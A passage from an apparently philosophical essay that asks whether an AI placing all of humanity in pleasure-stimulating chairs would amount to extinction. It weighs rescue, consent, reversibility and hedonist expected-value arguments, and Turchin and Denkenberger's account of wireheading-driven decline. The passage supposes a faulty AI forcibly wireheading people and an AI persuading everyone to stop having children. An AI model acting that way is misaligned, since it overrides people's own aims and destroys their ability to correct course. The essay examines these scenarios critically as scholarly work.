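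A more practical worry is that calling these people extinct could lead others to neglect their duties to them. Suppose a few unaltered humans return from a long voyage by ship. If they conclude that humanity is extinct, they may switch off the machines keeping the wireheaded people alive to save power, and kill eight billion people. Greenblatt's rule of counting drastically altered people as dead is useful for forecasting, but the crew should not use it to decide how to treat the people they find.

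The crew would also have to decide whether to free people who love their chairs and would object. They could switch off the current for one person at a time before asking, as Leentjens and colleagues did with their Parkinson's patient, and let anyone who still wanted the chair return to it. If the AI had erased people's old aims, switching off the current wouldn't restore those aims, and the crew would need a record of what each person had been like. People born in the chairs would have no earlier aims to restore and would need something closer to an upbringing.

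If wireheaded people could be rescued, one objection is that their condition, unlike extinction, might not be permanent. Eight billion people whose old minds the AI had stored would be more like patients in a coma than like a vanished species. One reply is that a state nobody will ever reverse is permanent in practice, even if reversing it is physically possible. But an observer would find it hard to know that nobody ever will. Greaves makes this point about a totalitarian takeover. If a catastrophe is an actual loss of most of the future's value, someone living just after the takeover can't be certain that one has occurred, because the regime might fall. If it is a loss of *expected* value, they can tell immediately that one has occurred. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the chairs fail soon and humanity recovers completely, and a 90 per cent chance that they last and destroy 95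 per cent of the future's value. The expected loss is 0.9 × 95, or about 86 per cent.

Conservationists use a stricter standard for "extinct". According to IPBES, the Red List of threatened species requires no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. By this standard, we could call the chairs a catastrophe on the first day, but we could not call humanity extinct while there was a reasonable chance of rescue.

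Another objection is that the argument would make every large cultural change an extinction. A twelfth-century monk might think that people today have lost most of what made life worth living, and conclude that humanity has already gone extinct in the normative sense. The defender can answer that people in the intervening centuries could argue about each change and sometimes reverse it, and that people today can still read the monk's books and decide that he was right. Keeping everyone's values as they are would be no safer. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a future locked for ever into the values of 21st-century humans as "outright dystopian", and ask readers to imagine that someone had frozen morality thousands of years ago. Wireheading would also freeze people's values, after reducing them to almost nothing. The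 defender's answer therefore works for the chairs, but less well for the orderly society that an AI steers over twenty generations, because its members can still revise their aims.

Hedonists object that the chairs are a gain, and if hedonism is true, they are right. But few people can be certain that it is true. Suppose a hedonist is 90 per cent confident. The chairs are worth 100 if hedonism is true and 5 if it is false, in which case an ordinary future would be worth 60. Wireheading everyone now has an expected value of

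0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5.

If humanity waits, finds out whether hedonism is true and then chooses accordingly, the expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96,

minus the cost of the delay. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a thousand years of thinking would cost roughly a tenth of a point. Even a fairly confident hedonist therefore has a reason to leave people able to choose. The weak point is the assumption that people would find the right answer and act on it. A hedonist may expect them to go on refusing the chair out of mere attachment to the lives they have, as some of Nozick's refusers apparently did.

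### Changing the case

The claim about extinction depends on several features of the imagined case, and some matter more than others.

Consent would remove only some of the objections to wireheading everyone. Torres imagines an AI that uses good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that the species dies out over about 120 years. Equivalence theorists would see nothing bad in this. Sidgwick, who did count the further losses, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. If an AI instead persuaded everyone to take a chair, it would avoid the wrong of forcing them, but projects, relationships and the capacity to correct mistakes would still end. Adults also can't consent for babies who will be born into chairs.

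Whether wireheading amounts to extinction depends greatly on how many people are wireheaded. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. As Torres reports, Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far greater than the difference between the first two, because only the last war destroys the whole future, although most people think the first difference is greater. Similarly, if the AI put 99 per cent of humanity in the chairs, the remaining 80 million people could continue human culture and perhaps free the rest. Far fewer might be enough, since estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to survive range from 150 to 40,000. But two free people on an island would not save humanity in any sense that most of us care about. Finneron-Burns considers a pair of survivors who can barely feed themselves and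 have no hope of rebuilding, and thinks humanity is already over in that case.

Reversibility matters about as much as scope. If people spent alternate years in the chair, as in Blueberry's scenario, they would lose only half their time. If the AI dismantled the libraries and kept no record of anyone's mind, people who were later rescued would still have to rebuild human culture almost from nothing.

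The abilities that people retain matter most, because with enough of them wireheading would not amount to extinction, even if everyone were wireheaded forever. If an implant made people constantly cheerful but left them able to fall in love, quarrel and change their plans, they would be wireheaded by definition, but nobody would call them extinct. The harder case is someone who could reconsider the chair but never wants to. Plenty of people never reconsider their religion or their marriage, and nobody thinks they have lost the ability. A fair test is whether they would respond to a good reason. Suppose someone tells Ana that her sister is in the next room and needs help. If Ana gets up, she still has an aim of her own and can act on it. If she understands every word but stays where she is, her theoretical ability to stand up matters little.

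### A slower decline

Wireheading could also lead to extinction in the ordinary sense. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, is mostly about people who take up brain stimulation voluntarily, with no machines to look after them. They might stop working, having children, maintaining what civilisation depends on and caring for their health.

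Turchin and Denkenberger argue that societies have coped with earlier addictions because these spread slowly or affected only a small part of the population. A catastrophic addiction would need to be simple to use and easy to obtain, perhaps as instructions that anyone could copy. Its users would want to share it, and its harm would not be obvious until it was widespread. In 2018, they thought an explosion of brain-stimulating technologies could come within 10 to 30 years.

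They still think it very unlikely that wireheading alone would cause human extinction, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at once. Most people who know about hard drugs never try them. People also like variety, which makes a single button less attractive, and natural selection would favour those who resisted.

A made-up example shows how slow the decline could be. Suppose each generation would otherwise replace itself exactly, but a fifth of its members take up wireheading and have no children. After n generations the population is

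8 billion × 0.8ⁿ.

The population would take 55 generations, or about 1,650 years, to fall below 40,000. The decline would probably be even slower, because everyone in later generations would be descended from people who had resisted. The greater danger is that a society with fewer workers and failing infrastructure would collapse, eventually leading to extinction.

This forecast doesn't carry over to forced wireheading. Turchin and Denkenberger mention that a faulty AI might wirehead humans because it thinks they want this. Such an AI would not have to wait for everyone to make the same choice, so Turchin and Denkenberger's main reason for thinking extinction unlikely would no longer apply. But if its machines also fed people and raised their children, the causes of the decline would be gone too, and the species could last as long as the machines did. If the machines broke down, people who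 wanted nothing except their chairs would stay in them until they died of thirst, and humanity would be extinct by every definition.
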